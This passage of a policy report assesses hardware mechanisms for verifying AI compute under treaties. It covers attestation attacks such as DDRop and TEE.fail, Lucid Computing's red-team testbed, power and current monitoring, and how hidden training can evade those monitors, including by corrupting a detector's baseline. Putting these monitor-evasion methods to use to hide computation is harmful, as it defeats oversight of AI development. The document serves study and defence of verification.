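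DDRop gets a genuine processor to sign a false attestation, so an owner may not need to steal anything. A weakness in the connection between verifier and enclave can also be enough to defeat attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server but sent its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

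### Which prototypes depend on such a key

These prototypes and products need a signing key to stay secret on hardware that the prover may control:

- AIGovTool relies on Intel's SGX key, and a borrower with a stolen key could pose as the enclave and receive the model unprotected.
- AICert relies on the key of Azure's virtual TPM, so a state running its own cloud would already control it.
- Lucid Computing's AI Passports rely on Intel's and AMD's enclaves and inherit their weaknesses.
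- Lucid's location design relies on the identity of its add-on board, which none of the published attacks targeted.
- NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence relies on the GPU's own key for its attestation check.
- Tinfoil's and Phala's services rely on CPU and GPU keys together, as does the clean room that Pour Demain tested on Tinfoil's enclaves.
- FlexHEG relies on keys in its guarantee processors, which is one reason its designers want a strong enclosure.

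Others would still work if every Intel, AMD and NVIDIA attestation key leaked:

- Amodo Design's taps use no chip maker's key, although the fastest versions need a secret hash key of their own.
- The secure gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues relies on simple optical parts and on processors that each side supplies for itself.
- Amodo's memory wipes rely on a time limit and an accurate list of the machine's memory.
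- Recomputation with DiFR relies on the verifier's own copy of the model, running on hardware it has reason to trust.
- Tee and Happel's GPU fingerprints rely on physical differences between chips.
- Petrie's off-switch blocks store only the regulator's public key in the main design, though the regulator still has to guard the matching private key.

Amodo's bandwidth limiter and TamperSec's enclosure are harder to classify. The limiter can count bytes and the enclosure can detect drilling without an attestation key, but a remote verifier needs proof that the limiter is running or that the enclosure's alarm has not gone off. If that proof is a signature, someone has to protect the signing key.

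### Replies to the attacks

Keeping the owner away from the memory slots would stop every interposer in the table. A sealed enclosure could do this if someone the verifier trusts first checked the server for interposers. The best evidence for enclosures still comes from the certified key-storage servers, and nobody has published a comparable test on an AI server.

A surprise inspection could find DDRop's board, because an owner probably has to leave it in place to keep making new forgeries. TEE.fail would be harder to catch this way, because the owner can remove the equipment after getting the key, and inspectors who arrive later will see an ordinary server. Inspections therefore work best when seals or cameras cover the time between visits.

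Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are starting to check who holds the machines that run their enclaves, using location checks or lists of approved processors in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* has an organisation endorse its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* ties a report to a known data centre. These measures are sensible when the operator is a reputable cloud company. Under a treaty, the operator's endorsement gives inspectors little assurance, but they could make their own list by registering each processor and sealing it in place. The list would also let them detect reports from unlisted machines, which ordinary attestation accepts.

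Tee and Happel's fingerprints would leave no stored key to steal, but nobody tried to imitate a chip in their bench test. A fingerprint also provides no information about the software running on the GPU.

A verifier could also combine several kinds of evidence, so that a forged report would have to match the network traffic, the recomputed answers and the chip count. This seems the most promising response to these attacks, because none of the published ones affects an optical splitter or makes a wrong answer match the approved model. But the sources have to fail independently. TEE.fail defeated reports from both an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU through the CPU. Buying from both Intel and AMD doesn't help much either, because DDRop affects both. Nobody has yet published a test of taps, recomputation and attestation together against an attacker.

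Replacing keys more often is the cheapest measure, and AMD already builds it into SEV-SNP. In simplified form, each processor starts with a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and derives a secret for every lower firmware version by hashing:

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ).

Firmware version 10 receives *s*₁₀. If an attacker steals *s*₁₀, AMD can release version 11 and verifiers can demand signatures based on *s*₁₁. The thief can compute *s*₉ and everything below it but cannot reverse the hash to get *s*₁₁. The design works only while the root stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted the root from Milan, which let them compute the key for every version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

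Even where the root is safe, replacing a stolen key protects only against past thefts, because an owner who still has the server and the interposer can extract the new key in the same way. Replacing keys does not help against DDRop, which does not involve a stolen key.

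## Lucid Computing's testbed with an independent red team

In 2026, Lucid Computing announced an 18-month project to fit verification equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, at a government-funded European research institute. In the tests, outside specialists will attack several sources of evidence together while the servers continue to do real work.

The institute, its country, the project's funder and any results are unconfirmed. Amodo described the testbed as already running in the second half of 2026, so the project will probably end in late 2027 or the first half of 2028.

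Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid also closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November, with Juniper Ventures and Lionheart Ventures among the investors. Part of the money is for a "dedicated AI verification cluster", which may or may not be the European testbed. Lucid has a second test site, a cabinet in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the company offers researchers free use of the cabinet if they publish their findings, but does not guarantee them any GPUs.

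### Three claims and one job

The first version of the testbed covers claims about where computation runs, how the chips are used, and which model is loaded. Suppose the institute wants one server to answer queries with an approved language model for six hours. Lucid plans to publish its manifest format by the end of the project, so the contents in the first step are illustrative.

1. The operator signs a job manifest, a declaration of the planned work that software can read. It might give the server's identity, the model's hash, the type of work, and the expected amount of computation and traffic.
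2. The add-on management board from Lucid's location product starts first, checks the other components' firmware and identifies the server.
3. The CPU and GPU enclaves attest to the software and the model they have loaded.
4. While the job runs, the board signs power readings. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper, which limits data rates, enforce the agreed network rules. They record measurements of the traffic but not its contents.
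5. A component inside the cluster, called the Assurance Node, compares all this evidence with the manifest and applies the agreed rules.
6. The node issues a signed receipt that is chained to the previous one.

In a simple chain, each receipt's hash also covers the one before it, much as the TPM registers in AICert build on earlier measurements. If someone alters receipt 40, every later hash changes, and a verifier that already holds the hash of receipt 50 will detect the change. As with other workload certificates, a chain cannot reveal a job that never received a receipt, and anyone who steals the node's signing key can sign false receipts.

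A foreign verifier also has to decide how much to trust a receipt. The IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft format for receipts from AI models running in enclaves, treats a receipt as evidence that a verifier still has to check against the underlying attestation. The draft omits GPU attestation and chaining, both of which Lucid's design needs. Lucid's node applies the rules itself, so its receipt is closer to a verdict than to evidence. A verifier that does not trust the node would need the underlying evidence as well. How Lucid will protect the node is unconfirmed.

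Lucid says overlapping checks avoid reliance on a single root of trust. This largely holds for the claim about the model, because the enclaves' keys are separate from the board. But the board supplies the server's identity and the power readings, so an attacker who controlled it could undermine the claims about where computation runs and how the chips are used.

Lucid also plans to build a version of recomputation for the red team to attack. Because the network equipment discards the contents of the traffic, the verifier would need some other way to confirm that the prompts and answers it rechecks are the ones the servers processed.

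### How power readings become an estimate of computation

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier can estimate how much computing took place from the electricity the chips used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power draw as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ is the overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. Over a whole job, the number of operations is therefore

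*C* = (*E* − *E*₀) ÷ *r*,

where *E* is the total energy, *E*₀ is the overhead energy and *r* is now an average.

Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts for six hours, and 100 of those watts are overhead. The remaining 500 watts add up to 10.8 million joules. At 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, the GPU performed about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

But *r* varies, and the operator can influence it. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers because fewer transistors switch. On an NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation in one common 16-bit format, and between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules across all the formats they tested. A verifier that assumes 2 picojoules when the true figure is 1 will miss half of the computation.

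Lucid aims for an error of at most 10% against H100 benchmarks. That seems achievable for known workloads, because a benchmark normally fixes the number format and the inputs.

### How much work fits inside a 10% error

Suppose the operator declares 100 units of work. An honest job may produce an estimate as high as 110, so a verifier that wants no false alarms has to accept anything up to 110. If the estimate happens to be exact, 10 undeclared units can pass. If the operator can make it 10% too low, a true total of 122 produces an estimate of 110, and 22 undeclared units pass:

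1.1 ÷ 0.9 − 1 ≈ 0.22.

If each of the 16 GPUs performs 4 × 10¹⁴ declared operations a second, the testbed completes about 1.7 × 10²² in 30 days. A hidden 10% of that, or 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, could train a small model with 3.7 billion parameters on 74 billion tokens, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. On 100,000 GPUs working at the same rate, the hidden 10% would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 10 months. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than that. With 22% hidden, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take a little over four months.

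The estimate would therefore expose an operator who did twice the work it declared, but could miss a serious training run spread over a large cluster. A total also does not show whether the chips were training a model or running one.

These calculations also assume that the 10% figure holds when the operator is trying to defeat it. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on an A100. An honest run did its declared work with numbers that take more energy to multiply. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations with numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved to do hidden work in a more efficient format. Both runs used the same total energy, but in the most successful case the hidden work equalled 41% of the chip's capacity, nearly twice the declared work.

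They also calculated upper limits on the hidden work that a power reading could miss. Each row of the table includes the conditions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under matching conditions, including clock speed | 34% |
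| Each hidden operation takes at least as much energy as in the two AI model components tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work in a faster format can include more operations than the chip could perform in the declared format. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of determining the clock speed is ready for use against a hostile operator, and that without one the limit stays at about 100%.

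The limits come from measurements on A100s, and nobody has measured them on H100s or extended them to a whole facility. They also depend on a trustworthy meter outside the chip, but Lucid's readings would come from a board inside the server, where the operator can reach it. Lucid's enclaves could remove some of the uncertainty by attesting to the declared model and perhaps its number format.

### What changes in the current can add

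More detailed readings can also help identify the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an H200 hosted by Amodo Design. Software learned the normal patterns of permitted work (inference and idling) without needing examples of cheating, then flagged anything that looked different. During a test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

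This is a good bench result for a claim such as "this cluster ran only inference", although the test used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

The method also depends on a clean recording of normal work. In one test, Kimpson set the alarm threshold using periods of idling that the software had not learned to treat as normal. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training would have exposed the problem. An operator could also corrupt the recording deliberately. Adding 90 seconds of training to the data used to set the threshold completely hid one form of disguised training, but the monitor still passed a check with ordinary training. A cooperative institute would probably let Lucid make a clean recording,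 but a treaty verifier would have to supervise the recording closely.

### Targets and division of roles

Besides the power estimate, Lucid Computing has set three acceptance targets:

- detecting when somebody moves GPUs without authorisation
- detecting network traffic above the approved limits
- fixing every vulnerability rated High or Critical that the tests reveal.

Lucid gives no detection time or permitted rate of false alarms for its two detection targets, which makes them less informative. A monitor that takes a month to detect a missing GPU is far less useful than one that takes a minute, and one that constantly raises false alarms may be useless. Lucid may be unable to meet its repair target, because a physical attack like TEE.fail exploits the processor's design, which Lucid can't change. That target would also be easier to meet with a weak red team, which would find fewer flaws.

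Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute plans the attacks without Lucid reviewing them first. They agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results are published even if they are bad for Lucid. How long an unrepaired flaw may stay secret is unconfirmed.

The planned classes of attack are replacing firmware, forging attestation, falsifying power readings, hiding or flooding network traffic, collecting information that leaks through physical signals, and tampering with the hardware. Including physical attacks is especially valuable because chip makers exclude them.

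### What a successful test would prove

If the institute follows these rules, its results will be much stronger evidence than a demonstration under conditions that Lucid chose. Lucid would also find it hard to hide an embarrassing result, which matters because the company has just raised money from investors. Because the equipment has to work alongside real jobs, the tests may reveal faults that would not appear in a laboratory.

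But the institute has agreed to host the equipment and presumably gains nothing by hiding a training run. The red team's budget and skills are unconfirmed, and a system that withstands a small team for a few months might still fail against a national laboratory with years to prepare. The institute may also hesitate to try attacks that could damage servers its researchers need.

Lucid says that the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The testbed has sixteen GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and the design cannot show what happens on undeclared machines that lack the equipment. Lucid expects to limit and measure leaks through physical signals, but not to eliminate them.

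The small scale also limits which defences the institute can test properly. Random routing of queries, for example, offers little protection with two servers, because a message meant for one would still reach it half the time, compared with 1% of the time among 100 pods.

Two servers are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms well. Even if both ran for the full 18 months, they would provide only three server-years of data. With no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one per server per year, at 95% confidence. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers of this size, so at that rate inspectors there could face about 34 false alarms a day.

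Lucid says that if the architecture withstands the red team's attacks, it will be ready to develop into a reference design and scale up. That seems premature after one round of attacks on two servers. Any major repair would change the system, so the red team would have to attack it again, and a larger version would need its own tests of installation and false alarms.

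## Published assessments of how close the prototypes are to adversarial deployment

Lucid's testbed covers only one design and has produced no published results. Two assessments are broader. Amodo Design, which builds some of the equipment, has graded the remaining engineering work, and Samar Ansari of the University of Chester has rated 20 mechanisms from published literature.

### Amodo's progress report

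In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both countries would move almost all their AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. In its *Verification SITREP* (short for situation report), Amodo graded the work that the plan's network taps and recomputation would need. The report's exact date and grading criteria are unconfirmed.

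The grades in the table come from Lucid Computing's summary and from *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of such a system in software.

| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; ways of coping with answers that do not repeat exactly |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting; tap installation; physical security and audits; detection of hidden signals |
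| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; a fully repeatable inference system; reproducing network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

That covers 12 of the 17 workstreams. *Fides* gives overall totals of 4 active, 7 not on track, 6 not started and 1 uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one total must be wrong.

Some of Amodo's grades look harsh. It lists new taps and bandwidth limits as not started, although it has built a bandwidth limiter and hashed live traffic at 400 Gbit/s. It gives a repeatable inference system the same grade, although DeepSeek has released software that makes a model's answers repeatable. Amodo was probably grading progress towards equipment that Plan A could use, so early versions did not count.

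Amodo's grades fit the public record. Engineers have published bench results for hashing, wipes and recomputation, but nobody has published a test of tap installation or of a secure recomputation server. Amodo could still benefit from a pessimistic report, because gaps attract funding and it sells the engineering to fill them.

According to *Fides*, six of the 17 workstreams are entirely physical, including tap installation, shielding, and security and audits. Its developers say their code makes solid progress on seven of the other 11, though on simulated data. More programmers could speed up that part fairly cheaply. The physical part needs equipment, a data centre to install it in, and people to try to get round it.

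### Ansari's ratings

Ansari reviewed work on computer hardware and AI governance published between 2022 and 2026, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each by its most advanced public version. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, made without an expert panel or new tests, and secret work could be further ahead. Several mechanisms have more than one rating because an easy version is much closer to use than a secure one.

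| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; classifying workloads when the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; physical inspection |
| Near-term | Location checks in software; chip registries; limits on networks outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; attestation fit for governance; proof of how a model was trained; flexHEG; off-switches |
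| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' signatures; network limits built into chips |

Ansari cites a workload classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on an operator who disguises the work, so the version meant to resist evasion gets the lower, near-term rating.

Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. Domestic regulators can rely mostly on tools that exist or nearly exist. For a treaty, Ansari names six core mechanisms. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable. For control of chip-making supplies, Ansari rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as currently deployable and fuller production controls as near-term. The other four mechanisms (on-chip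 counting, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches) still require research and development.

Ansari estimates that these mechanisms would take at least six to eight years, based on 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Those figures add up to 5.5 to 8 years. If work had begun when Ansari published in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034.

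Governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Under the pessimistic estimate, only the fastest schedule would be in time.

Some of the ratings soon became outdated. Ansari put software location checks in the second grade, but NVIDIA now runs a location service on more than 100,000 GPUs. Ansari's criteria give production systems the top grade, although nobody has published an attack on the service or figures for its accuracy. Ansari also wrote that no analysis had worked out which bandwidth limits would block training without harming honest users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements on that question three months later, and Lucid has since calculated a limit for larger clusters.

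### Why the estimates differ

Astral Codex Ten is much more optimistic, saying that Plan A's verification technology could be ready in one to two years. The blog's author wrote some of the plan and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so this is an insider's estimate. It doesn't contradict Ansari's, because Plan A relies mainly on devices added to existing data centres, while Ansari's six to eight years are for features built into new chips. Ansari's list does not include network taps or memory wipes.

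The estimates also assume different levels of cooperation. In Plan A, both governments want the agreement, tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers, and admit each other's auditors. Money and access would then be much easier to get than they are now. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on this kind of verification, and possibly as little as £5 million.

Even so, one to two years looks short for equipment that a rival state could rely on. That period runs from July 2026 to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lucid's project will probably finish in late 2027 or the first half of 2028, and it will have tested two servers whose owner wants the test to succeed. Petrie and Aarne estimated two to four years for added devices, if integration was easy.

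Ansari considers inspection ready and Amodo considers it not on track, probably because they are assessing different tasks. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count machines. But Plan A also needs assurance that nobody adds a cable that bypasses the taps after the inspectors leave, and there is much less experience with that.

The assessments also assume different adversaries. MIRI assumes a prover that loses if caught cheating even once, which gives the verifier an advantage that defenders in computer security rarely have. Ansari considers states that can plant a flaw in every chip of a production run, so a design that works well against MIRI's prover could fail against them.

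Two other reports are less useful for estimating a date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and co-authors, came out of a workshop and focuses on open research questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, has authors from two dozen institutions, including MIRI, CNAS and IAPS. Those three have also published their own proposals, so agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger field.

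Cankaya's 2026 system overview for MIRI describes a design and doesn't show that the parts are ready. Cankaya calls the plan to check evidence mainly in sealed environments "tentative", and says cryptographic proofs could replace it if they mature. A separate note by Cankaya on taps lists basic engineering questions that are still open, including whether light that has passed through a splitter needs amplifying and how best to tap a link that spreads its data over several fibres. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration on existing servers that only run models.

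### The prototypes compared

The table puts the main prototypes on the five-stage scale. "None" in the fourth column means that no outside attack has been published.

| Prototype | Stage | Largest hardware tested | Outside attack | What is public | Main missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool | Demonstration | One Intel processor, no GPU | None on the tool; researchers broke SGX | Code | A processor that resists its owner |
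| AICert | Demonstration | One rented virtual machine | None | Code | A root of trust outside the cloud provider's control |
| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | Close to pilot | Over 100,000 GPUs | None | Code that runs on customers' servers | Published accuracy and false-alarm rates |
| GPU fingerprints | Bench | 24 H200s | None | Method | A faster program, and attempts to imitate a chip |
| Pour Demain's clean room | Bench | Eight H200s | None | Method | A trial with a developer's secret model |
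| Amodo's traffic hashing | Bench | One 400 Gbit/s link | None | Method and results | A device that keeps up with small frames |
| Secure gateway | Demonstration | Simulation only | None | Design | Hardware that runs at full speed |
| Amodo's memory wipes | Bench | One H200 server | None | Method and results | A wipe of a whole rack, including disks |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's bandwidth cap | Bench | Four A100s | None | Method and results | Enforcement outside the prover's machines |
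| DiFR | Bench | A100s and H200s, number unconfirmed | One evasion, on a software copy | Code | Attacks by a prover who knows the threshold |
| Amodo's recomputation pilot | Under construction | One rack of H200s, planned | None | Outline | Operating records |
| Lucid's testbed | Working towards attacked pilot | 16 H100s | Planned | Outline; full design promised | Red-team results |
| FlexHEG | No complete device confirmed | Power measurement only | None | Design | A working device |
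| TamperSec's enclosure | Below demonstration | Unconfirmed | None | Job descriptions only | Sensor measurements |
| Ulyssean's tap | Cannot be placed | Unconfirmed | None | Nothing confirmed | Any published result |

*Fides* reports a small evasion test of Token-DiFR, using a version rebuilt from its source code. The simulated cheat always chose the verifier's most likely token, and Token-DiFR still detected the cheating. Real cheats would have many other options, so this is only weak evidence that the method resists attack.

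Fleet Intelligence is the only entry with published evidence of use on more than 24 GPUs. It has scaled further because it was built for customers who agree to install it, and it needs no independent devices or inspectors. Systems designed for less cooperative owners have run on a few servers at most.

### From 16 GPUs to 100,000

Lucid Computing calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips "unsolved". A rough calculation shows which parts become difficult at that scale. It assumes eight GPUs per server, as in the testbed, so 100,000 GPUs would fill 12,500 servers. The other assumptions, listed in the last column, are illustrative, not measured.

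| | Testbed: 16 GPUs | Cluster: 100,000 GPUs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | 4 to 18 | 25,000 to 112,500 | One management board per server, plus one to eight network cards |
| Time to check every installation | 1 hour | 6,250 hours | One team takes 30 minutes per server |
| Device failures | One every 3 to 13 years | 500 to 2,250 a year | 2% fail each year |
| GPU replacements | About one a year | 5,000 a year | 5% need replacing each year |
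| Highest false-alarm rate per server | 26 a year | One every 240 years | The verifier can investigate one false alarm a week |

The number of devices depends heavily on where the verifier collects evidence. Cankaya's generous allowance for external traffic implies about 75 taps for a cluster of this size. If every GPU had its own network link and every link needed a hashing server like the one Amodo Design tested, the 100,000 hashing servers would fill almost 4,800 racks. The GPUs themselves would fill only 3,125, at four GPU servers per rack. External taps are therefore by far the easiest to scale, but the verifier then relies entirely on finding every cable that leaves the building.

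Inspectors also have to check that each device is genuine and correctly connected. Ten teams working six hours a day would need 104 working days to check every server once. They would have to seal each server after checking it, or the owner could alter the first servers before the teams reached the last.

Checking a random sample is much quicker. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the servers, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and ten teams could check the sample in two and a half days. But if the owner has altered only ten servers, a sample of that size would include at least one of them just 22% of the time. Those ten servers would hold 80 GPUs, which is too few to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time but enough to adapt a stolen one.

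Lucid will probably learn very little about failures from the testbed. If each of its four devices has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of even one failure in 18 months is about 11%. The large cluster would have between one and six failures a day. A failed device can either cut off its server or let it keep running unmonitored. Cutting off the server could interrupt a job that uses thousands of other servers, so owners will prefer to let it keep running, but a cheat could then break a device on purpose to avoid monitoring.

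Ordinary repairs cause a similar problem. Five thousand GPU replacements a year is about 14 a day, and after each one somebody has to register the new GPU, check the server and reseal it. At 30 minutes each, this would keep more than one team busy every day of the year. It would also give the owner's technicians a legitimate reason to open servers many times a day.

False alarms are probably the hardest part. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises no more than one false alarm per server every 240 years, a team would need about 720 server-years of operation without a false alarm. The two-server testbed would take 360 years to collect that much data, while a pilot on 1,000 servers would take about nine months.

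Existing monitors are far from this standard. Kimpson's current probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, 100,000 GPUs with the same monitor would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could wait for repeated alarms before acting, which would filter out many random false alarms but give a cheat more time.

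All these figures are based on the assumption that failures are independent, but some won't be. A faulty firmware update could set off alarms on every management board at once. The verifier would then have to decide whether 12,500 alarms came from one software bug or from an attack disguised as one.

### The optimistic case

Optimists can point out that most of the parts already exist. Exchanges use FPGA taps, network cards can limit bandwidth, and nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras. Engineers can add all of these to existing data centres without waiting for new chips. The field has received so little money that its slow progress is not strong evidence that the problems are hard.

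The verifier doesn't have to catch every violation. Training a frontier model takes many chips for weeks or months, which gives the verifier many chances to notice. In one *Fides* simulation, a device that hid a training step among permitted work had about a 46% chance of being caught in each monitoring period, and more than a 99% chance over ten periods. The real detection rate would depend on the taps and the owner's methods, but repeated checks help if the owner cannot learn to avoid them.

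Amodo also expects governments to use the technology alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, so an owner would have to both fool the equipment and keep everyone involved quiet.

The equipment might be affordable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Rodriguez and Cox estimates that Plan A's hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. Cankaya's figures allow a rough check. At about $47,000 per GPU, the 100 million H100 equivalents forecast for 2027 would cost $4.7 trillion. External taps would cost under 0.01% of that, or less than $500 million, while storage taps would cost $14 billion to $23 billion. These totals are probably too high, because newer chips give more computing for the money. Even so, single-digit billions seems realistic for external taps but optimistic if the verifier also wants to monitor storage everywhere.

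### The pessimistic case

Pessimists have better evidence than optimists about what attackers can do. Academic groups with less than $1,000 of equipment have already defeated attestation on current server processors. Milton, who is optimistic about the technology, thinks red-teaming it will require experts with nation-state experience, but no published plan includes such a team yet.

False alarms also weaken the argument that a cheater loses if caught once, because one genuine alarm will be weak evidence of cheating when dozens of faults occur each day.

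The prototypes depend on vendors for more than attestation keys. Amodo used an NVIDIA network card in its hashing tests, so a government that distrusts NVIDIA would want taps built with another supplier's parts.

None of the prototypes can solve the problem of undeclared chips on its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the paper behind the secure gateway, places them outside its scope. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents is right, the remaining 1.5% is 1.5 million, enough for 15 clusters the size of the one in the scaling example. The Project calculates that a secret programme on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave time to act, but the calculation depends on how quickly algorithms improve, which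 is very hard to predict.

Better training methods could also help cheats. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The machines training one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such models are still well below the frontier, but if the methods keep improving, bandwidth caps will restrict training less and small hidden sites will become more useful.

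### Evidence that would change the estimates

The optimistic case would be much stronger if a capable government laboratory attacked a complete system for months, with full physical access, and left evidence every time it succeeded. A 1,000-server pilot with few false alarms would help almost as much, because it would show that inspectors could take each alarm seriously. Either result would matter more than a faster hash or a more accurate classifier.

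The pessimistic case would be stronger if Lucid's red team got past the attestation, power readings and network checks in a single attack, because the argument for layers assumes they fail separately. It would also be stronger if Amodo's pilot could not reliably match honest traffic to honest answers, even with a cooperative owner.

Neither kind of test would settle the dispute over hidden chips, but governments could run an exercise to measure how well inspectors find them. Milton recalls that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A government could similarly hide a few thousand of its own GPUs and ask a separate team to find them from sales records, electricity use and satellite images.
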